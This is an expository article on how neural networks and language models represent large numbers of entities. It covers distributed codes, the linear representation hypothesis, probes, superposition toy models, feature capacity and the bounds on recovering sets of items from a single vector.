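# How Neural Networks Represent Large Sets of Entities

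## Entities, vectors and the places where a network holds information

An artificial neural network is a program that turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers by adding, multiplying and applying a few simple functions. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. An entity is any particular thing that one can ask a network about, such as a person, a city, a book, a company or an object in a story.

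Large models seem able to answer questions about millions of entities. In *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026), Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski describe a collection of facts drawn entirely from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They started by prompting the model for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, then prompted it about the entities in its answers, and so on. After 70 days they had 1,592,185 entities and 38.4 million facts, each a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Their companion paper, *GPTKB 2.0* (2026), reports that a human check of 200 triples against evidence from the web found 94.5 percent true and 2.0 percent false. The entity count is less certain, because it relies on a second model, GPT-5-mini, to determine whether two names referred to the same thing. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*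 (2025) reports 2.9 million entities from an earlier run on GPT-4o-mini, but runs of that generation mostly counted each distinct name as a separate entity.

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a vector to the next. A vector is a list of numbers, and its length here is fixed and called the model's width, d. OpenAI has not published the width of GPT-5.1, but Meta's openly released Llama-3.1-8b has a width of 4,096. How can a system with a few thousand numbers per layer tell apart a million or more entities and produce the right facts about each?

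### Vectors and the parts of a transformer

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. One can picture a vector of d numbers as an arrow in d-dimensional space, and for most of what follows the arrow's direction matters more than its length. Adding two vectors means adding their matching entries. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) give an example: if the vector for "dogs" is [2.0, −0.3] and the vector for "jump" is [0.6, 1.8], then the vector for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5].

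The dot product of two vectors is a single number, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For "dogs" and "jump", it is 2.0 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × 1.8 = 0.66. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, negative when they point in broadly opposite directions, and zero when they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles.

A network also uses dot products to read a vector. The dot product of "dogs" with itself is 4.09, while its dot product with the sum for "dogs jump" is 4.75. The extra 0.66 comes from "jump", whose vector points slightly in the direction of "dogs". This kind of error is called interference, and it would vanish if the two vectors were orthogonal. But a space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually orthogonal directions.

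Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that repeats the same few operations many times. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its embedding table has one row of d numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. At every position in the text, the model maintains a vector of width d called the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding. Each layer then adds to this vector twice.

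Attention makes one of the additions. The layer computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and "keys" from the vectors at the current and all earlier positions. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, rescales the results so that they are positive and sum to one, and adds a mixture of vectors from those positions in these proportions. Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position in the text to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, makes the other addition, working on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix (a grid of numbers) to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by another matrix to return to width d. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with one vector per vocabulary token.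 The token with the highest dot product is the most probable continuation.

### Activations, weights and text

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input, so they change with the input. Its weights are the numbers in its matrices and embedding table. Training sets the weights, which in ordinary use then stay the same for every input.

There are far more weights than activations. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to memorise triples in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*. In their variant of GPT-2, an older OpenAI design, each layer of width d has 12d² + 13d weights, of which about 4d² belong to attention and 8d² to the MLP. The embedding table adds d weights for every token in the vocabulary. At a width of 4,096, each layer has about 201 million weights, against 4,096 activations in the residual stream at each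 position, a ratio of roughly 49,000 to one. So "a few thousand numbers per layer" describes the model's working space. Storing facts in the weights explains much of how a model can recall millions of them, but it doesn't explain how the right ones get from the weights into a vector of width d.

The text also holds information, which is easy to overlook because the text lies outside the network. For example, Munich is the capital of Bavaria and also the title of a 2005 film. Shared names like this are common. Hu and colleagues count 131,990 entities in the GPT-5.1 collection that share just 41,275 names. They add a short description next to the name in the prompt, saying that this *Munich* is a historical drama. The text then holds the information about which Munich is meant, the weights hold whatever the network learned about the film in training, and the activations hold what the layers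 derive from both while the computation runs. Text can also supply entities that have left no trace in the weights, such as a character the user invented one sentence earlier.

The same name with a different description brings out different facts, which suggests that the activations for the film and for the city differ. Hu and colleagues write that language models have no native representation of entities, arguing that models train on strings of characters without a stable identifier for the thing behind each string. They are right about the training data, but it doesn't follow that two entities with the same name have similar activations.

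In *Distributed Representations*, a founding text on these codes, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) wrote that "patterns which are not active do not exist anywhere". This still holds for the weights of a transformer, which do not contain an entity's pattern while the network is not using it. The network can re-create the pattern because training has adjusted the strengths of its connections. But each connection helps to store many patterns, so one generally can't point to where a particular memory is stored.

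### Local and distributed codes

Hinton and colleagues describe two ways to represent entities with simple units. In a local code, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed code, a pattern across many units represents each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

With ten units that can only be on or off, a local code can represent ten entities, while a distributed code that uses every pattern, including the one with all units off, can represent 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Twenty-one units have 2,097,152 patterns, enough to give every entity in the GPT-5.1 collection its own. A network that only has to deal with one entity at a time therefore needs very little width to tell a million of them apart.

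Another advantage of distributed codes is that similar things can have similar patterns. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by adjusting the connections from the active units in the chimpanzee pattern. The gorilla pattern shares many of those units, so the network's output for gorillas changes too. In a local code, the chimpanzee and gorilla units have separate connections, so learning this fact about chimpanzees doesn't affect the output for gorillas unless the designer adds a mechanism to spread it.

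The distributed code becomes ambiguous when two entities have to be present at once. Suppose one entity's pattern consists of units 1 and 2, and another's of units 3 and 4. Activating both entities turns on units 1 to 4. But the entities with patterns 1 and 3 and 2 and 4 together produce the same state, and so does the single entity whose pattern is units 1 to 4. The 1,024 entities form 523,776 possible pairs, but the units have only 1,024 possible states, so an average state would have to stand for more than 500 different pairs. The local code avoids this ambiguity because each set of its entities produces a different state. It uses the 1,024 states to represent every possible set drawn from its ten entities, whereas the distributed code uses the same number of states to represent single entities from a much longer list.

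One compromise is to give every entity a pattern with exactly two units on. The ten units can then name 45 entities, and each state that two entities produce together fits three different pairs instead of hundreds. Adding activations, as the residual stream does, helps a little more than merely switching units on. A unit that belongs to both patterns then has the value 2, which identifies the pair when the patterns overlap. The ambiguity remains for units 1 to 4 above, where every unit has the value 1 whichever pair is present. How many entities one can recover from a sum depends on how many there are to choose from, how many are present at once and how carefully one has chosen their patterns. Even a perfect list of what is present would leave the binding problem of who does what to whom, since "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same sum.

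### Features as directions

In a trained network nobody assigns the patterns, so researchers need a hypothesis about what form they take. The most influential one is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made popular. It concerns features, meaning properties of the input whose values the network encodes: whether the text is in French, whether it mentions a dog, whether its tone is positive. According to the hypothesis, each feature has a fixed direction in the space of activations, and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the current value of its feature:

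h = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ, with i running from 1 to M.

Here h is the activation vector of width d, M is the number of features, zᵢ is the value of feature i for the current input, and vᵢ is the direction of that feature, also a vector of width d. The "dogs jump" example has two features, both with value 1. The equation also covers local codes, in which each direction lies along the axis of a single unit. The word "linear" applies only to the step from feature values to activations; computing a feature's value from raw text, such as whether the text mentions a dog, can be arbitrarily complicated. M can exceed d, in which case some directions must overlap and the features are in superposition.

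Elhage and colleagues argue that networks represent features as directions because most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, so the next layer can pick out such a feature in a single step. The early evidence came from word embeddings, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". That evidence was less consistent than its fame suggests. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that GloVe, a well-known set of embeddings, scored 75 percent on one test of such analogies and below 30 percent on a larger one.

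Lee and colleagues think the strong version of the claim, that networks represent every feature they use along a line, has clear counterexamples. For instance, transformers encode the days of the week and the months of the year around a circle. The weak version, that some features are linear, is almost impossible to refute, because any counterexample can be counted as one of the nonlinear features. They conclude that a claim of this kind has a definite meaning only for a named model, place in the network, feature and set of test inputs. This seems right, and it matters for entities in particular. The equation leaves open whether the Eiffel Tower has its own direction or is a sum of directions for features such as "tower", "Paris" and "iron". It also doesn't require the vector for a thing to resemble the thing. This differs from imagism, the view that thinking of something consists in having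 a mental image of it or of an example of it.

### Probes and interventions

The usual test for a linear feature is a linear probe. A researcher collects activation vectors for many inputs, labels each input with the feature's true value, and searches for a vector b whose dot product with the activations approximates the label. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as recovered on a set of inputs if the probe's error stays below a chosen tolerance on every input in the set.

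Garg and colleagues show that a probe can point in a different direction from the feature it reads, provided it is nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. In the earlier two-vector example, reading along "dogs" itself picked up an error of 0.66 from "jump". The probe [0.476, −0.159] gives 1 for "dogs", 0 for "jump" and 1 for their sum, up to rounding, although "dogs" and "jump" are not orthogonal. With a third word in the same two dimensions, this would no longer be possible for all three. So a probe that reads a feature successfully may be a poor guide to the direction in which the network writes it.

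A failed probe is weak evidence that a network lacks information, because the researcher may have tested for the wrong feature. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer that other researchers had trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes that classified discs as black or white were 62 to 75 percent accurate. Accuracy rose to 99 percent when the probes instead classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network had represented the board relative to the player about to move, rather than by color.

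Even an excellent probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. Lee and colleagues separate two claims that papers on the subject often conflate: that a feature has formed, meaning it can be decoded from the activations, and that later layers use it to produce the output. To support a claim about use, researchers intervene by changing the activation vector partway through the computation, running the remaining layers, and checking whether the output changes as expected. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and increasing its value steered the model's text towards the bridge. McCoy and colleagues make a more precise edit. In the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they move "clever" from the subject to the object, and the network continues as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the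 clever lawyer".

Interventions still don't give a full explanation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features on a six-level scale, with decodability near the bottom and causal effect on behaviour at the fifth level. To reach the top level, a feature-based account has to predict the results of interventions not used to construct it.

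## Fitting more features than dimensions

At most d directions in d dimensions can be mutually orthogonal. Given d orthogonal unit vectors, any other vector is a weighted sum of them, and each weight is the vector's dot product with one of them. A vector orthogonal to all d would have only zero weights, so it would be the zero vector. Feature number d + 1 must therefore overlap with at least one of the others. But the overlap can be very small, and allowing small overlaps makes room for an enormous number of directions.

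### Nearly orthogonal directions

From here on, every direction has length 1 unless stated otherwise, so the dot product of two directions lies between −1 and 1. Suppose we build random directions by setting each of the d entries to +1/√d or −1/√d with a coin flip. The dot product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so its typical size is 1/√d, or about 0.016 at a width of 4,096. Large dot products are very rare, since the chance that a given pair's dot product exceeds ε in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). M directions form fewer than M²/2 pairs, so if M is no larger than e^(dε²/4), the expected number of pairs above ε is less than one. Some set of M directions must therefore have no such pair.

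With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.12, this argument guarantees room for 2.5 million directions, more than one for every entity in the GPT-5.1 collection. With ε = 0.15, it guarantees ten billion. Doubling d squares the guaranteed number, so the number grows exponentially with d. Mathematicians often derive the same result from the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which states that any N points can be mapped into a space whose number of dimensions is proportional to (log N)/ε², with no distance between two points changing by more than a fraction ε. Applying the lemma to the origin and the tips of M orthogonal arrows gives M nearly orthogonal arrows in far fewer than M dimensions.

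The overlaps can't all be arbitrarily small, though. The Welch bound states that in any set of M directions, with M greater than d, at least one pair has an overlap, ignoring its sign, of at least

√((M − d)/(d(M − 1))).

For d = 1,000 and M = 10,000, the bound is √(9,000/9,999,000), or about 0.03. As M grows further, it rises only slightly, toward 1/√d, which is 0.032 here. For very large M, the largest overlap in real arrangements is much higher than the bound.

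A second bound applies to the sum of the squared overlaps between all pairs of different directions. If each pair is counted twice, this sum is at least M(M − d)/d. Shi and colleagues derive the bound from the matrix of all M² dot products. This matrix has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main axes. The eigenvalues add up to M, so their squares add up to at least M²/d. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries in the matrix. The M diagonal entries are the dot products of each direction with itself, and each equals 1. Subtracting them leaves at least M(M − d)/d for the overlaps between different directions.

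For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and a regular pentagon meets it exactly. Each direction in the pentagon has two others at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.809. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, so the total over all five directions is 7.5.

The interference between features depends on how many are active at once. In the best arrangement of 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, each direction's squared overlaps with all the others add up to 9. If every feature is active with a value of 1 and the overlaps are a random mixture of positive and negative, the typical interference on each readout is √9 = 3, three times the signal. With only twenty other features active, it falls to about 0.13. Researchers call features sparse when each is active on only a small fraction of inputs, and nearly everything that follows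 depends on sparsity.

### Two features in one dimension

Overlapping directions are useful only if a decoder can still recover the features. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines superposition by two conditions. Each feature must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. The paper measures accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery gives 1, and always guessing the feature's average gives 0.

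The smallest example stores two on/off features, z₁ and z₂, in a single number, h. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. The features have opposite directions, +1 and −1, so h = z₁ − z₂. The decoder estimates z₁ as ReLU(h) and z₂ as ReLU(−h), where the ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. If only the first feature is on, h is 1 and the estimates are correctly 1 and 0. If only the second is on, h is −1 and the estimates are correctly 0 and 1. The decoder fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and both estimates are 0.

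This happens with probability p², and each feature's squared error is then 1. An on/off feature has variance p(1 − p), so

R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

A ReLU readout achieves an R² of 0.89 when each feature is active a tenth of the time, and 0.99 when each is active a hundredth of the time. A linear readout can only rescale and shift h, which cannot separate z₁ from z₂. Because each feature contributes half the variance of h, the linear readout's R² never exceeds 1/2, however rare the features are. A researcher who tried only linear probes might therefore conclude that the network had stored both features badly, even though a ReLU can recover them almost perfectly.

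One could instead give the first feature the whole dimension and always read the second as 0. The total squared error is then p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing is better if p is below 1/2. Always guessing p for the second feature, rather than 0, would reduce the error to p(1 − p), and sharing would then be better only if p is below 1/3.

Three features fit into a plane similarly, with their directions 120 degrees apart and every overlap equal to −1/2. If one feature has the value t and the others are 0, the readings along the three directions are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, so recovery is exact. If two features have the value 1, their readings are 1/2 each, so the decoder identifies them but halves their values. If all three have the value 1, the directions cancel and h is the zero vector, just as it is when no feature is active, so no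 decoder can tell these two inputs apart. A decoder that finds the smallest set of features able to produce h would, however, recover two active features exactly. Such decoders need much less width than linear ones when many features are active.

### The toy models

In these examples somebody chose the directions. Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself, and as far as they knew, nobody had yet unambiguously shown superposition of features in a neural network. They trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the true features. The input is a list of M feature values. Each is 0 with probability 1 − p and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into h = Σᵢ zᵢvᵢ, a vector of width d, and then reads every feature back along its own direction:

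zᵢ′ = ReLU(vᵢ·h + bᵢ).

Here bᵢ is a learned constant called the bias. Training adjusts the biases and the directions, including their lengths, to minimise the loss, Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − zᵢ′)², averaged over inputs. The importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts.

One experiment had twenty features and five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. A model without the ReLU learned the five most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. The model with the ReLU did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it also stored less important ones, at first in pairs with opposite directions, like the two features on a line. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important gradually did so too.

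The reason is clearest for inputs with just one active feature, which make up most of the nonzero inputs when p is small. The interference on each inactive feature is then proportional to its overlap with the active one. If the overlap is negative, the ReLU removes the interference without affecting the real signals. If the overlap is positive but small, a negative bias can push the interference below zero, though it also slightly shrinks the real signals. Without the ReLU, interference of either sign adds to the loss, and storing an extra feature never reduces the loss enough to make up for it.

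The changes between strategies were abrupt. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance, from 0.1 to 10, and how often each feature was active, from every input to one in a hundred. They trained ten networks at each setting. Across these settings, the second feature went from absent, to sharing the dimension, to having it to itself. They also calculated the loss of three candidate solutions: keeping only the first feature, keeping only the second, and representing both in opposite directions. Where two of the loss curves cross, the best solution switches from one to the other, and the slope of the lowest loss changes abruptly. Tom McGrath, in a comment published with the paper, calculated the loss exactly and found a further range of settings in which two important features that are often active point the same way and the network does not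 distinguish them.

With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed regular shapes. Each shape occupied its own few dimensions, orthogonal to those of the other shapes, so a feature interfered only with others in the same shape. The arrangements resemble solutions of the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other would spread out on a sphere.

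| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Dimensions per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −1/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −1/3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | several values | 3/8 |

The shapes deform when the features are not identical. In a pentagon of features active on 5 percent of inputs, making one feature more frequent pushed the others away from it, and making it rarer drew them closer until the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the rare feature disappeared. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and suspected that some of it was peculiar to their model.

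### How much of a dimension a feature gets

The last column of the table is a special case of a more general measure. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call it feature capacity. For a direction of any length greater than zero, it is

Cᵢ = |vᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(vᵢ·vⱼ)²,

where |vᵢ| is the length of vᵢ and the sum includes j = i. A feature orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. For a pentagon, the sum is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so each feature has 1/2.5 = 2/5. The capacities of all features together can't exceed d, which makes width something like a fixed budget. Capacity measures geometry only. The three features in the plane have 2/3 of a dimension each, and this figure gives no hint that one input defeats every decoder.

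Scherlis and colleagues ask how a network should divide its capacity among features to minimize the loss. In the best allocation, a little more capacity must reduce the loss equally for every feature whose share is between 0 and 1; otherwise, moving capacity between two of them would reduce the loss further. They solve this for a simplified network with a quadratic output function and independent features whose average is zero. The result depends on kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square, which is high for features that are usually zero and occasionally large. When kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, the most important features get their own dimensions, moderately important ones share dimensions, and the least important get none. Below 3, each feature gets either a full dimension or none. If a feature is active with probability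 p, taking the values +1 and −1 with equal chance when active and 0 otherwise, its kurtosis is 1/p, so sharing becomes possible when it is active less than a third of the time.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, use the same limit on total capacity to explain where the regular shapes come from. They trained 3,200 of the toy networks with 1,024 features each, at widths from 16 to 512, and found that the capacities added up to almost exactly the width every time. Their analysis uses the frame operator, a d × d matrix made by multiplying each feature's direction, written as a column, by the same direction written as a row, and adding up the results for all the features. Unlike a table of dot products, it doesn't depend on the order in which the features are listed. Its eigenspaces are the parts of the space that it stretches by a single factor, and they are orthogonal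 to each other. They proved that if the capacities add up to exactly the width, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace cover it evenly.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails form an opposite pair along the remaining axis. The frame operator stretches the plane by 3/2 and the axis by 2, and the inverses of these factors, 2/3 and 1/2, are the capacities in the table. The features form two groups that don't interfere with each other, which a list of five directions would hide. This analysis improves on cataloguing shapes, but it depends on the capacities adding up to the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues checked that only in toy models, and even there some features spread over several eigenspaces when sparsity was high.

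### Neurons that respond to several things

Much of the interest in superposition comes from neurons that are hard to interpret. A neuron is a single unit, or one coordinate of an activation vector, and researchers call it polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, a network that classifies images. One neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars. Another responded to clock faces, tall walking birds and combination locks.

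Superposition can produce polysemantic neurons, because when directions outnumber coordinates, they can't each have their own. But such neurons also arise without superposition. If two features lie along the two axes of a plane, rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still orthogonal, so a linear readout still recovers both features perfectly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number* treats polysemanticity as a consequence of this freedom to change coordinates. The argument works for the residual stream of a transformer, where one can rotate all the activations and adjust the weights to match without affecting the output. It works less well where the network applies a ReLU to each neuron, since rotating the vector before the ReLU changes what the network computes. In toy models with a ReLU on the hidden neurons, Elhage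 and colleagues found neurons dedicated to single features when the features were often active, and increasingly polysemantic neurons as the features became sparser.

A neuron can also come to respond to unrelated features by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, found that this can happen even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron, and training that favours sparse activations can leave them there. So a neuron that responds to both lipstick and boars doesn't show that the network has run out of dimensions. Interpretations of individual neurons are also uncertain. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that score highest along a direction, and found coherent themes about as often for random directions as for real neurons.

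### When features occur together

The original toy experiments mostly used independent features, but real features are not independent. For example, a text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Elhage and colleagues also tested correlated features, and found that their networks kept them orthogonal if there was room and otherwise placed them close together. Still, the standard account treated interference as noise to minimize and filter out. Prieto and colleagues show that this account is incomplete.

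Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on word statistics from Wikipedia. Each input is a list of 10,000 zeros and ones recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding very common ones such as prepositions, appear in a passage. The network compresses this list, for example to 1,000 numbers, and then reconstructs it. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" have positive overlap, so when both words are present, each strengthens the readout of the other. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The directions for the months form a circle, because January shares passages with February and December more often than with August. No two months are orthogonal, but a linear decoder still recovers them with an R² of 0.98.

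The word "Beatles" and the surnames of the band members are too rare to get nearly independent directions, yet the network reconstructs them with R² values above 0.5 in real passages. When one of them is the only word in the input, R² is close to zero. The network detects "Beatles" largely from the words that usually accompany it, while a negative bias and the ReLU help prevent false detections in other passages about pop music. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the passages that contain "Beatles". This seems to work well for typical text, but when a rare name appears among unusual words, they help little, and the name's own direction may be too weak for the network to reconstruct it.

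A very narrow layer favours this kind of code, and so does weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights. Filtering out noise requires every feature to keep a direction of roughly unit length, so the squared weights add up to about M, whereas a code that exploits correlations can work with a total of about d. In an experiment with twelve features whose correlations form a ring, the networks arranged the features in a circle at widths below 6 and in opposite pairs at widths from 6 to 10. At width 12, they gave each feature its own dimension. A single network can also use both mechanisms. In a network of width 800 trained on the word data, a linear decoder was enough to reach an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder.

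Circles and maps in a network's activations don't always come from correlations. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to answer questions such as whether one American city lies north-west of another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so there were no correlations to exploit, but a linear probe could still read the coordinates of held-out cities with an average R² of 0.98. The cities formed a map because the task required two numbers for each of them, latitude and longitude. Accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the part of the vectors that carried these numbers, and to 22 percent when they removed that part instead. A map of a thousand cities can therefore come from just two features, without superposition.

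### Do large models use superposition?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy models. A model of width 4,096 must use overlapping directions if it has 4,097 or more linear features, and it probably needs at least that many to represent everything it can distinguish. A large number of entities doesn't prove that a model has more features than dimensions, because it could build millions of entity vectors from a much smaller number of attributes. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either, because they have several possible causes, and Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each contributes in trained models. Stronger evidence would be a single decoder that recovers more known features from one layer than the layer has dimensions.

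*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) uses a toy model to study scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss falls as the model grows. It compares two regimes. In weak superposition, the network represents only the more frequent features, and its loss depends mainly on the ones it leaves out, so the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. In strong superposition, the network represents far more features, all of them overlapping. If their directions are spread about evenly in d dimensions, the average squared overlap is 1/d, and the error from interference should fall in proportion to 1/d whatever the frequencies are. Simulations mostly confirmed this, although the exponent changed when the frequencies dropped off steeply enough. Among toy models of the same width, those with stronger superposition had lower loss.

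Liu and colleagues then fitted the loss of openly released language models and found that the part that depends on the width d fell as d to the power −0.91, with a margin of 0.04. At that rate, doubling the width would cut this part of the loss by 47 percent, where the theory predicts 50. The result is close to the predicted exponent of −1, and they regard it as quantitative agreement, but −1 is still more than two margins away, and other mechanisms might produce a similar exponent. They counted each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined only the last step of the model, where every token has its own vector. There are usually many more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors have to overlap. The model still picks out likely tokens, which probably makes this the clearest case of superposition in a language model. They did not examine how the layers in between represent people or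 places. A stronger test of the theory would change the amount of interference while keeping the width fixed, and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

Adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make a network fail, offer another indirect clue. When feature directions overlap, an attacker can change many features slightly so that their interference adds up on a single readout. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues also describe experiments by Stevinson and colleagues with small classifiers. Once the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. In larger image models, the evidence is correlational. Two groups that estimated the number of features in different ways disagree about whether training against attacks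 reduces that number.

The exponential counts at the start of this section describe how many directions fit into a space, not how many features a large model has, even if it does use superposition. A network also has to compute its features, which is more demanding. Shi and colleagues also report that Adler and Shavit considered networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of statements of the form "features A and B are both active". With a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, the number of outputs can grow only about as fast as d²/log d, because the weights must specify which outputs to compute and a fixed number of d × d matrices has only on the order of d² weights. This limit applies to networks that must handle every possible list, so a particular set of features with some regularity could take far fewer weights.

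## Recovering a set of items from one vector

A simple way to store several items in one vector is to add their vectors. The sum does not depend on the order of the items, so it encodes a set, except that an item added twice counts double. To recover the set, a decoder must determine which k of the M possible items were added.

### The membership test

Suppose each item i has a random unit vector vᵢ in d dimensions, and h is the sum of the vectors of the k members of the set. The score of item i is the dot product vᵢ·h. A member's own vector contributes exactly 1 to its score, and the other members contribute their overlaps with it. A non-member's score consists entirely of overlaps. Two random unit vectors typically overlap by about 1/√d, so k independent overlaps add up to noise with variance k/d. Members therefore score about 1 and non-members about 0, with a standard deviation of √(k/d)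 (very slightly less for members). A natural test is to accept every item that scores above 0.5.

For a set of 50 items from a list of 10,000, using 1,000 dimensions gives a standard deviation of √0.05, or 0.224, so the threshold lies 2.24 standard deviations above the average non-member. About 1.3 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 126 of the 9,950 non-members pass, along with all but perhaps one of the 50 members. With 10,000 dimensions, the threshold is seven standard deviations away and practically no non-member passes, but every item could then have its own axis, so the sum saves no dimensions. The useful range is in between. About 2,800 dimensions give one false positive on average, and about 4,500 give a 1 percent chance of any mistake.

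Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves a version of this that doesn't rely on the bell curve. If h contains no other noise, every score is within ε of its correct value with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2M/δ).

For the example with δ = 0.01, this requires 5,800 dimensions, somewhat more than the estimate of 4,500, as expected for a guarantee. The required width grows in proportion to k but only with the logarithm of M, so lengthening the list of entities adds little to it. If the 1.6 million entities in the GPT-5.1 collection had random directions, a vector of width 4,096 could hold about 43 of them at a time with one false positive on average. A real residual stream also has to carry everything else the model needs at that position, and its directions aren't random. Related things tend to have overlapping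 directions, so false positives would probably be concentrated among items similar to the members of the set.

Attention produces weighted averages instead of sums. In an equal average of k vectors, a member scores about 1/k, and the noise shrinks by the same factor. Vompa makes the same point about the normalisation steps in transformers, which rescale the whole vector, so signal and interference change together and the items remain equally easy to tell apart. But the threshold has to change with the scale, and a decoder with a fixed threshold would need to know roughly how many items are present. In *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that when pairs of vectors are stored in a matrix, the ratio of squared noise to squared signal is also the number of stored items divided by the width.

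### Most sets and every set

The membership test works for nearly all sets, but it fails for some even at 10,000 dimensions. Any given item's overlaps with the other 9,999 items have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the 50 largest average about 0.029. If the set consists of exactly those 50 items, the overlaps add up to 1.45, so the original item, which is not in the set, scores higher than most of the real members. There are about 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 items from 10,000, so even a minute fraction of them is a vast number of sets for which the test fails.

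Garg and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring one linear map to recover every list of feature values with at most k nonzero entries, to within ε. One way to meet this requirement is to keep every overlap below ε/k, so that k of them can't add up to more than ε. Random directions achieve this once d is about (k²/ε²) log M. The k is squared because the permitted overlap shrinks in proportion to k, and the required d grows with the inverse square of that overlap. In the example, overlaps must stay below 0.01, which takes roughly 370,000 dimensions by the counting argument for nearly orthogonal directions, far more than the 10,000 that orthogonal directions would take. With 50 items present, this construction only starts to save space when the list has more than about half a million entries.

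Garg and colleagues also prove that a cleverer arrangement can't help much, since the width d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(M/k). Their proof considers the table of dot products between all M probes and all M features. Overlaps between feature directions aren't enough to prove the bound, because probes need not point along the features they read. They even construct a code in which linear recovery works although the feature directions are all nearly parallel to one another, and so are the probes. If recovery works, the diagonal entries of the table are close to 1. The table's rank, the number of independent rows it has, can't exceed d. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. So if d is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem in graph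 theory then implies that such pairs are so common that some probe has at least 2k strongly interfering features. At least half of those push the probe's reading in the same direction, so an input with k of them active produces an error larger than ε.

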